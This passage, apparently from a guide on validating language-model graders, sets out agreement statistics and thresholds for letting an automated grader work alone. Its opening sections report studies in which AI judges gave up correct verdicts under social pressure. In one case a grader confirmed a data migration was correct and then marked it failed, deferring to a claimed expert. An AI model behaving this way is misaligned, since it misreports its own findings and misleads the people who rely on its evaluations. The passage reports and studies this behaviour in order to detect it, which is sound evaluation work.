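Claude Opus 4.7 changed 287 of its 747 correct verdicts (38 per cent) and corrected 150 of its 232 wrong ones (65 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 78 of its 731 correct verdicts (11 per cent) and corrected 81 of its 247 wrong ones (33 per cent). Both models corrected wrong verdicts at a higher rate than they changed correct ones, and the gap was similar, at 26 points for Opus and 22 for Sonnet. Sonnet's overall accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent, but Opus's fell from 76 to 62 per cent because most of its verdicts were initially correct and it changed so many of them. A team should look at both rates as well as the difference between them.

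The graders had often found the right answer before abandoning it. In one case, the grader confirmed that all 200 customer records had moved correctly, then marked the task as failed and wrote that it deferred to the expert. A panel of models classified the harmful changes and found this pattern in 75 per cent of Opus's and 67 per cent of Sonnet's.

Pressure can also build up over a conversation. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, including spotting unsafe content and telling AI-written text from human writing. After each model's first verdict, the researchers pushed for the opposite one by expressing mild doubt, giving a counterargument, claiming expert authority, or claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. One appeal to expert authority changed 21.5 per cent of two-way verdicts, and one claim that three reviewers disagreed changed 32.3 per cent. After ten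 turns, the figures were 26.0 and 43.5 per cent.

The study's overall range for scripted pressure was 25 to 71 per cent. When another language model adapted each new challenge to the conversation so far, the average across the nine models was between 62 and 91 per cent, depending on the task. The researchers had chosen borderline items, which raised the figures for scripted pressure. Those figures were 5 to 13 points lower on an unselected sample from one safety dataset, while the figure for adapted challenges barely changed.

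Under scripted pressure, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes were from right to wrong. This is bad for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models resisted good challenges more than bad ones. If a model started with 60 right verdicts out of 100 and gave in every time, 60 per cent of its changes would also be harmful. Detecting indiscriminate deference requires separate change rates for initially right and initially wrong verdicts, as in the other two experiments.

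### Matching replies on difficulty

Grader B may have kept its verdicts only because the replies were clear, so its good result needs a further check. The false overrides used replies on which the grader and reviewer had agreed, and those are probably easier to grade. For example, almost any grader will keep a "fail" verdict on a reply that cites no source at all. The verdict on a disputed reply is more likely to depend on a footnote or an ambiguous rule.

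Easy replies make a grader look more independent than it is, so they can't explain why Grader A deferred on 20 of 24 replies that were probably easy. But they could explain much of the difference between Grader B's two rates.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) show how much a question's difficulty can matter. They gave eight models logic puzzles and had a user push a wrong answer for three turns. They excluded conversations in which the model had already given that answer. Each puzzle had an easy question, where a single clue ruled out the wrong answer, and a hard one, where the model had to combine at least four clues. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4 per cent of conversations on easy questions and 29.7 per cent on hard ones.

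Models yielded mostly when they could not solve the puzzle themselves. On hard questions, they gave in 35.5 per cent of the time when they could not reliably find the answer alone, and 3.5 per cent when they could. Yang and colleagues call the first case "deference" and the second a "flip", though in both the model adopts an answer because the user gave it. When the researchers let two of the models reason at maximum length, neither gave in on any hard question. A team whose grader yields only on difficult replies might therefore try more reasoning or better source material.

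This may not work for every grader. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the two Claude models changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated longer, so a long investigation doesn't prove that a grader is judging independently. The extra work didn't necessarily cause the changes, because difficult items may have led to both.

A team can match replies on difficulty by having several other graders judge all of them without any pressure. *Jagged Judges* found that the size of the majority among its nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would later change than repeated runs of a single model. If 10 of the 24 disputed replies split a panel of five graders three to two, then 10 of the 24 replies chosen for false overrides should too. The pilot has only 28 replies that both the grader and the reviewer failed, so the team may need the reviewer to judge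 more replies to find enough hard ones.

Suppose Grader B switches on 9 of 24 false overrides after matching. Its switching rate has risen from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent, which is still half its rate for true overrides. The grader does respond to whether a correction is right, but the earlier test overstated how much because its false overrides were easy to reject.

The team could also build matched pairs, as Yang and colleagues did. It could write two versions of a claim about the same journal article, one that the abstract plainly contradicts and one that only a table footnote contradicts.

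### If the reviewer sets the standard

A clinician who decides what the medical chatbot may say might object that a grader should switch when overridden if the clinician's judgement is the standard. On that view, Grader B fails to follow the standard when it resists false overrides.

The clinician has a point about a single reply. If the clinician fails it, the team can record a fail whether or not the grader agrees. Some teams may want the grader to see the reviewer's opinion, since it can prompt a useful second look. Brown and colleagues found that about a third of the corrections their notes produced came from a decisive new check. When they told Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, harmful changes fell from 18 to 5 per cent, but helpful changes also fell, from 30 to 12 per cent.

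The full run contains thousands of replies that the clinician will never see. The grader will have no verdict to follow on those replies, so it has to apply the rule behind the clinician's verdict in the pilot.

Suppose the clinician overrides a pass because the cited study was in mice and the claim is about patients. A grader that only defers will fail that reply but keep passing others that base claims about patients on mouse studies. The correction won't carry over to a new session unless someone adds it to the prompt or retrains the model. If the team writes the rule into the rubric and the grader can apply it, the grader will also fail replies the clinician has never mentioned that have the same flaw.

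The team can find out by testing the grader on new replies with no verdict attached. They might collect 20 replies that cite only animal studies to support a claim about patients, and 20 that mention animal studies but also cite a sound trial in patients. In this example, the clinician judges all 40 blind, fails the first 20 and passes the rest. A grader that has learned the rule might fail 17 of the unsound replies and 2 of the sound ones, while a grader that has only become stricter might fail 17 of the unsound replies and 14 of the sound ones.

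Without the sound replies, the two graders would look the same. The lopsided examples in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues had this second kind of effect and made the grader too lenient. When three of its four examples were acceptances, the grader wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

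## Which statistic should describe agreement between grader and reviewer?

For the 200-reply pilot, a team could truthfully report agreement of 0.88, 0.82 or 0.63 between the grader and the reviewer. All three figures come from the same counts: 28 replies that both failed, 148 that both passed, 12 misses and 12 false alarms. They differ in how much they correct for agreement by chance.

### What each measure counts as chance

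*Raw agreement* is the share of replies on which the two verdicts match, which here is (28 + 148)/200 = 0.88. It doesn't correct for chance agreement. The grader and the reviewer each pass 80 per cent of the replies, so their verdicts would often match even if neither had read the replies.

*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Imagine that the grader and the reviewer each keep their own share of fails, 20 per cent, but hand them out at random. They would both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the replies and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, so they would match on 68 per cent. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible above it:

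kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from random verdicts in the same proportions, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead. Observed disagreement is 24/200 = 0.12. Expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the grader's and reviewer's pooled 400 (80 fails and 320 passes) differ, which is about 0.321. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.321 = 0.626. With two raters and pass-or-fail verdicts, alpha is usually close to kappa. Its advantage is that it also works with more raters, missing verdicts and scores on a scale.

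*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. In Kilem Gwet's model, raters guess on only some items, and a guess matches the other verdict half the time. He estimated how often guessing happens as 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of fails. This is 1 when half the verdicts are fails and close to 0 when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Expected agreement is half of this estimate, or 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the pilot. AC1 is then (0.88 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) = 0.82.

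Sensitivity (28/40 = 0.70) and specificity (148/160 = 0.925) do not correct for chance agreement. Both use the reviewer's verdict as the reference, whereas the other measures would be the same if the grader and the reviewer swapped roles.

### What happens when failures are rare

Suppose only 4 per cent of replies in the full run are failures, against 20 per cent in the enriched pilot, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 replies, 40 are then failures, of which the grader catches 28 and misses 12. It passes 888 of the 960 good replies and wrongly fails the other 72.

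| | Pilot, 20% failures | Full run, 4% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.916 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.68 | 0.868 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.625 | 0.364 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.626 | 0.355 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.32 | 0.130 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Share of the grader's fails that are right | 70% | 28% |

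Raw agreement goes up because the full run has more good replies, and this grader is better at grading those than bad ones. Kappa goes down because random verdicts in the same proportions would already match on 86.8 per cent of the replies. AC1 goes up because its chance term shrinks as the verdicts become more one-sided.

The last row matters most to anyone acting on the verdicts. The grader fails 100 of the 1,000 replies, and the reviewer would overturn 72 of those fails. Readers couldn't tell this from the raw agreement of 0.916 or the AC1 of 0.90.

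Raw agreement and kappa can also rank two graders differently, so the choice of statistic can change which one a team picks. In *EJAI* (2026), pairs of people and two model-based graders judged whether an AI system's claims were faithful to their sources. With GPT-4o as the third rater, raw agreement among the three was 89.5 per cent and Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.25. With GPT-6 Astra, raw agreement was lower, at 86.3 per cent, but kappa was higher, at 0.29. The differences are small, and the two people alone reached a kappa of only 0.34.

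### Is the fall in kappa a defect?

Statisticians call high raw agreement with low kappa the "kappa paradox". Feinstein and Cicchetti discussed it in 1990, as Rao and Callison-Burch note in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, Gwet objects to kappa because it calculates chance agreement from all the ratings, although the raters did not make all of them by chance. For example, two doctors who pass 96 per cent of replies may do so because 96 per cent are good. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that Gwet also argued that expected chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas in kappa it can approach 1.

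That paper applied both statistics to clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and the corresponding AC1s were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The paper recommends AC1 because it stays closer to the percentage agreement. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also recommend AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, because they regard kappa as biased in such cases.

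Some researchers who test model-based graders therefore leave kappa out when one verdict dominates. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), annotators compared 200 pairs of answers, nearly all of which were meant to be equivalent, and agreed on 92.0 per cent. The paper reports an AC1 of 0.918 but no unadjusted kappa. If almost all the disagreements were between "equivalent" and some other verdict, kappa would have been about 0.1. The paper also reports a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa of 0.840, but that is 2 × 0.92 − 1, so it adds no information to the raw agreement rate.

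AC1 stays close to percentage agreement, which is a doubtful advantage because percentage agreement was what needed correcting. A grader that automatically passes every reply agrees with the reviewer on 96 per cent of the 1,000 replies in the example but catches none of the 40 failures. Its kappa is 0. Its AC1 is 0.96, higher than the 0.90 of the grader that catches 28 of the failures, so a team using AC1 to choose between the two would pick the one that catches none.

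Other papers on model-based graders favor kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that some graders gave mostly the same verdicts, yet their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative, particularly in one category of misuse. It treats the low figures as a warning about the graders and recommends reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends making kappa or alpha the main figure.

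Kappa's fall from 0.625 to 0.364 correctly reflects the second set of replies, where most of the grader's fails are wrong. But it is misleading about the grader, which catches the same share of failures in both sets. So kappas from pilots with different failure rates aren't comparable, and the kappa from an enriched pilot doesn't measure agreement on the full run.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid the problem as long as failures in the full run are about as hard to spot as those in the pilot. A team that needs one number for choosing between graders can average the two. This average, *balanced accuracy*, is 0.8125 in both columns of the table and 0.5 for the grader that passes everything. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that it is the right metric for judging model-based graders, and explains it through Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

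Kappa and AC1 also need separate benchmarks. The personality-disorder paper applied Landis and Koch's labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", to AC1 as well, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls that inappropriate because the two scales are not comparable.

### Five statistics that are the same number

A report on a grader may list several correlations alongside kappa. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, as long as the grader and the reviewer each used both verdicts at least once. Spearman's correlation, for example, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. With only two possible verdicts, ranking only relabels the two values, so the correlation doesn't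 change.

In the pilot, all five equal

(28 × 148 − 12 × 12) / √(40 × 160 × 40 × 160) = 4,000/6,400 = 0.625

A report that listed all five would seem to offer five pieces of evidence while offering one.

Kappa is also 0.625 here, but only because the grader and the reviewer each failed 40 replies. When their fail rates differ, kappa is closer to zero than phi. In the full run, the grader fails 100 replies and the reviewer would fail 40, so phi is 0.41 and kappa is 0.36. Rao and Callison-Burch consider kappa the only agreement coefficient that adds information, because its distance from phi reflects how much the two fail rates differ. That difference is easier to see from the rates themselves, 10 and 4 per cent.

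### Which way the disagreements go

None of these coefficients distinguishes a lenient grader from a harsh one. Suppose the 24 disagreements in the pilot were 20 misses and 4 false alarms, with the 176 matching verdicts as before. If there were instead 4 misses and 20 false alarms, raw agreement, kappa, alpha, AC1, phi and F1 would be the same, but sensitivity would rise from 58 per cent (28/48) to 88 per cent (28/32).

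In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, using rubrics with ten items for each research goal. To check their graders, they compared the verdicts of three models with the majority verdict of three experts per plan, on 100 machine-learning goals.

On the trained model's plans, GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts on only 39.7 per cent of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.10. Those two figures don't show whether it was erratic or consistently stricter than the experts. It was stricter, agreeing with 95.0 per cent of the experts' "violated" verdicts but only 29.3 per cent of their "satisfied" ones. All three graders showed this pattern on both the trained and the original model's plans, agreeing with 89 to 98 per cent of "violated" verdicts and 22 to 49 per cent of "satisfied" ones.

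The rest can be calculated from the published percentages. The experts passed about 84 per cent of the items, and GPT-5-Thinking passed about 25 per cent. The experts also failed only about one in five of the items it failed. A grader that failed the same share of items at random would have had a sensitivity of about 75 per cent and a specificity of about 25 per cent, while GPT-5-Thinking had 95 per cent and 29 per cent. So GPT-5-Thinking was far stricter than the experts and only somewhat better than random at identifying the items they failed.

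Goel and colleagues think the likely reason is that the experts and the automated grader treated partly fulfilled items differently. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. The grader passes an item only if it finds no violation of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vague steps and unnecessary cost. A team that saw only the kappa might look for a better model, when it first needs to decide whether a partly fulfilled item should pass.

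The same thing happens between graders. *ARE-bench* (2026) compared 9,874 pairs of verdicts from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. They agreed on 92.76 per cent, with a kappa of 0.717. Of the 715 disagreements, 648 were cases that DeepSeek failed and Qwen passed, and only 67 were the reverse. The paper had no human verdicts on these items, so either grader could be the inaccurate one.

The difference between the grader's and reviewer's pass rates is a simple way to report the direction of their disagreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this offset alongside accuracy and kappa for every grader. The offset needs to be reported with sensitivity and specificity because misses and false alarms can cancel out, as they do in the 200-reply pilot.

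### Scores on a scale

A strict grader can still pick the better of two plans if it is equally harsh on both. GPT-5-Thinking, the grader that passed so few items, also came closest to the experts when asked which of two plans was better overall. It matched the majority preference 75.3 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

*Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, while *agreement* requires the scores themselves to match. Suppose a reviewer gives five replies scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. A harsh grader scores each reply two points lower. An uneven grader is sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low.

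| | Harsh grader | Uneven grader |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 5, 8, 7, 9 |
| Exact matches | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Mean difference from the reviewer | −2.0 points | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.80 |
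| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The harsh grader has a perfect correlation with the reviewer and never once gives the same score.

*Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, wherever that line lies. *Spearman's rank correlation* uses only how the grader and reviewer rank the replies. *Mean absolute error* is the average gap between the two scores, ignoring its sign. The *mean difference* keeps the sign, so it shows whether the grader is harsher or more lenient than the reviewer on average.

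Ordinary kappa is a poor fit for scales because it treats a one-point gap as being as bad as a six-point gap. *Weighted kappa* gives more credit for smaller gaps. The common quadratic version squares each gap, so a two-point gap is four times as serious as a one-point gap. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. For the harsh grader, every squared gap is 4. The chance average, found by pairing each of the reviewer's five scores with each of the grader's five, is 8, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50.

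The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions. The consistency version ignores a constant gap between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. A grader that is always harsher than the reviewer by the same amount can therefore get 1.00 on the consistency version, so a paper that reports "an intraclass correlation of 1.00" without naming the version could be describing such a grader.

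Which grader is better depends on the use. If the team only wants to rank chatbots, the harsh grader is ideal. It is also easy to correct, since adding two points to every score makes its scores match the reviewer's, while adding a constant to the uneven grader's scores would not help. But without that correction, if a reply needs 6 points to be released, the harsh grader passes two of the five replies and the reviewer passes four.

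Real scales often have a threshold like this. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had a model grade answers to German law exam questions on the official scale of 0 to 18 points, where 4 is a pass. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with human grading and a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, along with rank correlation and mean absolute error. A grader that always scored two points below the examiners would correlate perfectly with them but fail every answer they gave 4 or 5 points.

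Comparing alpha with Spearman's correlation can help show whether graders disagree because one is stricter than another. Alpha drops when strictness differs, but Spearman's correlation doesn't. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models score the same 200 samples for each of its measures and calculated both statistics. The two were nearly identical, even on a measure where alpha was only 0.42. Different levels of strictness therefore couldn't explain the low agreement, because the models also ranked the samples differently.

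### What to report beside the number

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 recent papers and found that they rarely explained such choices as what happened to ties or to items a grader declined to judge. Their checklist asks for five things beside any single coefficient:

- the scale of the judgement, such as pass or fail, a choice between two answers, or a score from 1 to 5
- how the researchers handled ties and abstentions
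- coverage, the share of items on which the grader gave a verdict
- the confusion matrix, which is the table of counts for every combination of verdicts
- the level of aggregation, meaning whether the coefficient describes single criteria, whole items or everything pooled

The way the team counts abstentions can change the agreement rate a good deal. Suppose the grader in the pilot had answered "Unknown" on 20 replies: 8 of its 12 misses, 8 of its 12 false alarms, and 4 good replies it would otherwise have passed. If the team leaves those 20 out, agreement is 172/180, or 96 per cent. If it counts "Unknown" as a fail, agreement is 180/200, or 90 per cent. If it treats "Unknown" as a third verdict that never matches the reviewer's, agreement is 172/200, or 86 per cent.

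Each of these figures measures something different. The 96 per cent describes only the replies the grader judged, so it is useful only alongside the coverage of 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure would suit a team that withholds any reply the grader can't clear. All three figures are correct, but readers can't interpret any of them without knowing the rule used to calculate it.

The confusion matrix is the most useful item on the list, because readers can use it to calculate almost everything else and to check a paper's arithmetic. For instance, *Reliability without Validity* reports that graders matched the labels on 80 to 85 per cent of items in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, with a chance baseline of about one third and a kappa near 0.48. With that baseline, 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. A reader with the counts could find the source of the difference.

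The right statistic also depends on the grading scale. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) checked its graders against people on 80 cases. It uses kappa and percentage agreement for yes-or-no measures, quadratic weighted kappa for an ordered scale, and Spearman's correlation with mean absolute error for continuous scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports a statistic as missing when it is undefined, for example when one of the verdicts never occurs.

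### Choosing by question, one criterion at a time

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often do the two verdicts match on these items? | Raw agreement |
| How far is that above random verdicts in the same proportions? | Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| What share of the bad replies does the grader catch? | Sensitivity |
| What share of the good replies does it pass? | Specificity |
| How many of its fails would the reviewer uphold? | Precision, at the failure rate of the full run |
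| Is it harsher or more lenient than the reviewer? | Difference in pass rates, or mean difference in scores |
| Does it put replies in the same order? | Spearman's or Kendall's correlation |
| How close are its scores? | Mean absolute error, with weighted kappa or an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation |

For the medical chatbot, sensitivity and precision matter most, because a missed failure may reach a patient and every false alarm takes up a doctor's time. Kappa is a useful addition, mainly because it guards against reading too much into the 92 per cent agreement. How high each statistic should be and how precisely 200 replies can estimate it are separate questions.

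If the rubric has several criteria, the team needs these figures for each one. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), three models checked chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but their kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

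Pooling verdicts across criteria can almost completely hide poor agreement on one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with an easy criterion that applies to 80 per cent of items and has a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5 per cent and has a kappa of 0.2. Pooling gives a kappa of about 0.85, because most of the verdicts are on the easy criterion. Averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. If the hard criterion is about dangerous doses, readers need its kappa of 0.2 alongside either figure.

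However, a low kappa on one criterion does not prove that its wording is bad. When Goel and colleagues compared their three graders with one another, the guideline "no ethical issues" had raw agreement of 90 to 95 per cent but kappas of only 0.18 to 0.25, because nearly every plan was ethically sound. "Handles all criteria" had lower raw agreement, 80 to 84 per cent, but much higher kappas, 0.57 to 0.63. Before rewriting the ethics guideline, a team should count the violations in the set. If there are only a few, it needs more before it can tell whether the graders recognise them.

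## How much agreement is enough to let the grader work alone?

The grader in the 200-reply pilot has a kappa of 0.625 and an alpha of 0.626, which is "substantial" agreement by one well-known standard and too low by another.

### Fixed cut-offs

Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the most familiar labels for kappa in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, and people apply them loosely. The study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis reports a kappa of 0.80 between its two human raters, and calls it "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another.

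For content analysis, Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800. These cut-offs are conventions too, but he argued that they should be higher when a wrong conclusion would do more harm.

In essay scoring, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, wrote guidelines for using automated scores in high-stakes tests. According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memorandum from the testing organisation ETS, testing programmes commonly apply three of their criteria:

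- a weighted kappa or correlation of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores
- a loss of less than 0.10 compared with the agreement between two humans
- a gap of less than 0.15 standard deviations between the machine's average score and the humans'

The 0.70 threshold is based on the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which is the square of their correlation. Since 0.70 squared is 0.49, about half of the variation comes from the scoring model rather than from error. But the choice of half is a convention, and the arithmetic doesn't strictly apply to weighted kappa. The limits of 0.10 and 0.15 are also conventions, though they catch faults that a correlation misses. For example, the harsh grader that scored every reply two points too low correlated perfectly with its reviewer, but its average was off by more than a standard deviation.

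| Standard | Requirement | The 200-reply pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa of 0.61 or more for "substantial" | 0.625, "substantial" |
| Krippendorff | Alpha of 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions | 0.626, below both |
| Essay scoring, correlation | At least 0.70 | 0.625, fails |
| Essay scoring, loss against human agreement | Less than 0.10 | Unknown, because there was only one reviewer |
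| Essay scoring, difference in averages | Less than 0.15 standard deviations | 0, passes |

Williamson and colleagues treat agreement as one of several kinds of evidence. They also consider whether the scoring suits the test's purpose, whether it generalizes across tasks, and how it affects particular groups of test takers. Their guidelines are for automated scores that complement human ones, so a team that wants its grader to work alone is relying on the 0.70 threshold more heavily than they did.

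### A threshold that named no statistic

An agreement threshold that doesn't specify a statistic can pass almost any grader. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had four graders check disaster situation reports for 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and access constraints. The reports came from humanitarian organisations and language models. The graders marked each kind as present, partly present or absent.

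Kumar's plan required agreement of at least 0.7 between the grader and a person on 100 items, but didn't specify how to measure it. The scoring code, also written in advance, used raw agreement, while some of the notes specified kappa, so Kumar reported both.

| Grader | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.86 | 0.68 |
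| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.91 | 0.80 |

All four graders pass on raw agreement, but only Gemini passes on kappa. The raw agreement threshold of 0.7 was very low for this set, because 72 of the 100 items had the same human label. A grader that gave every item that label would have passed on raw agreement with a kappa of 0.

The overall figures also don't show that Luna was weaker on the machine-written reports, where its kappa was 0.47, than on the professional ones, where it was 0.76. Kumar was the only annotator and had approved the list of categories, so an independent expert might agree less with all four graders.

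### What published graders have reached

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies and compared the results of those that reported common measures of agreement with human experts.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

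The pilot's raw agreement of 0.88 is above the median for the reviewed studies, but its kappa is near the bottom of their range. One of those studies has a similar gap between the two measures, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

These ranges show how much agreement graders have reached, but they don't establish how much is safe. They also mix very different comparisons. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority only 51 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, and 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

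In the psychosis study, the kappa between the two people was 0.80. Only the best of the three graders, with a kappa of 0.75, would have met the requirement to be within 0.10 of human agreement. But the two people had no clinical training, so a grader that matched them wouldn't necessarily match a psychiatrist.

A single threshold for the whole rubric would also have been a mistake there. The three graders' majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, and 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. A team could reasonably automate the first check and have a person do the second.

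### Is human agreement a ceiling?

People often assume that a grader can't agree with a person more than two people agree with each other. Data from Casabianca and colleagues show that it can. Pupils described a picture, and markers gave each description 0, 1 or 2 points. Two markers' scores correlated at 0.823. The machine's scores had an estimated correlation of 0.993 with the *true score*, which is the average a description would get from many markers. The estimate comes from this formula:

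correlation with true score = correlation with one marker / √(correlation between two markers)

The machine's correlation with a single marker works out to about 0.993 × √0.823 = 0.90, higher than the 0.823 correlation between two markers. This was a favourable case, because ETS had built the scoring model from human ratings of the same task and the researchers chose an item with unusually good results. Still, even one such case shows that 0.823 was not a ceiling on the machine's agreement with a marker.

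Two markers can agree with each other less often than either agrees with a very consistent machine, because every marker makes some random errors. A comparison of two markers includes both people's errors, while a comparison of a marker with the machine includes mostly one person's. The same holds for pass-or-fail verdicts. If two doctors are each right on 90 per cent of replies and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A flawless grader would agree with each of them on 90 per cent.

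A grader can therefore exceed the human level of agreement. That doesn't prove it is more accurate than a doctor, because a grader that shares the doctors' common mistakes will also agree with them. And if the doctors rarely agree with each other, their level of agreement is a low standard to match.

A pilot with one reviewer can't measure this benchmark. The 24 disagreements would look the same whether the grader was wrong every time or the reviewer was wrong on ten of them. Having the reviewer judge the same replies again a few weeks later would only show how consistent one person is. To find out how often doctors agree, the team needs a second doctor to judge at least some of the replies blind.

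### The alternative annotator test

If a team would accept another doctor's verdicts, it has good reason to accept a grader that does the job equally well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this argument into a statistical test. They recommend using at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. With three invented doctors, Ames, Bose and Cole, the test works like this:

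1. Leave out Ames. For each reply, find the share of the remaining doctors who gave the same verdict as Ames, and the share who gave the same verdict as the grader.
2. Count how often the grader's share is at least as high as Ames's, and how often Ames's is at least as high as the grader's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, called ε (epsilon), from Ames's figure, because the grader is cheaper and faster. Test whether the grader's figure is significantly higher than the result. If so, the grader beats Ames.
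4. Do the same for Bose and Cole, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of doctors that the grader beats. The grader passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose the doctors judge 100 replies, and the grader and Ames give the same verdict on 80. On the other 20, Bose and Cole both side with Ames 10 times, both side with the grader 6 times, and split 4 times. The grader matches Bose and Cole at least as well as Ames does on 90 replies, and Ames matches them at least as well as the grader does on 94.

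With an allowance of 0.2, the grader's 0.90 has to beat 0.74, which it does easily. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.84. The grader's 0.90 is still higher, but with 100 replies the difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.07), so the grader doesn't beat Ames.

The allowance can therefore decide the result, and a larger one makes the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Experts get the largest allowance because their time is more expensive and their reliability makes them harder to match. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and almost none passed below 0.05. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests AI code reviewers, found that its grader's winning rate was 0 per cent with allowances up to 0.2, 67 per cent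 at 0.3 and 100 per cent at 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that researchers can justify, and they list how much harm mistakes could do as one of the grounds. For a medical chatbot, the price of a doctor's time is a reason for a large allowance, but the risk to patients is a reason for a small one. A team that copies the 0.2 allowance for experts has considered the price of the doctor's time but not the risk to patients.

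Rare failures are a more serious problem. Suppose only 4 of the 100 replies are bad and the three doctors agree on every reply. A grader that passes everything differs from each doctor on those 4 replies. Even with an allowance of 0.1, it would beat all three doctors and get a perfect winning rate without catching any failures.

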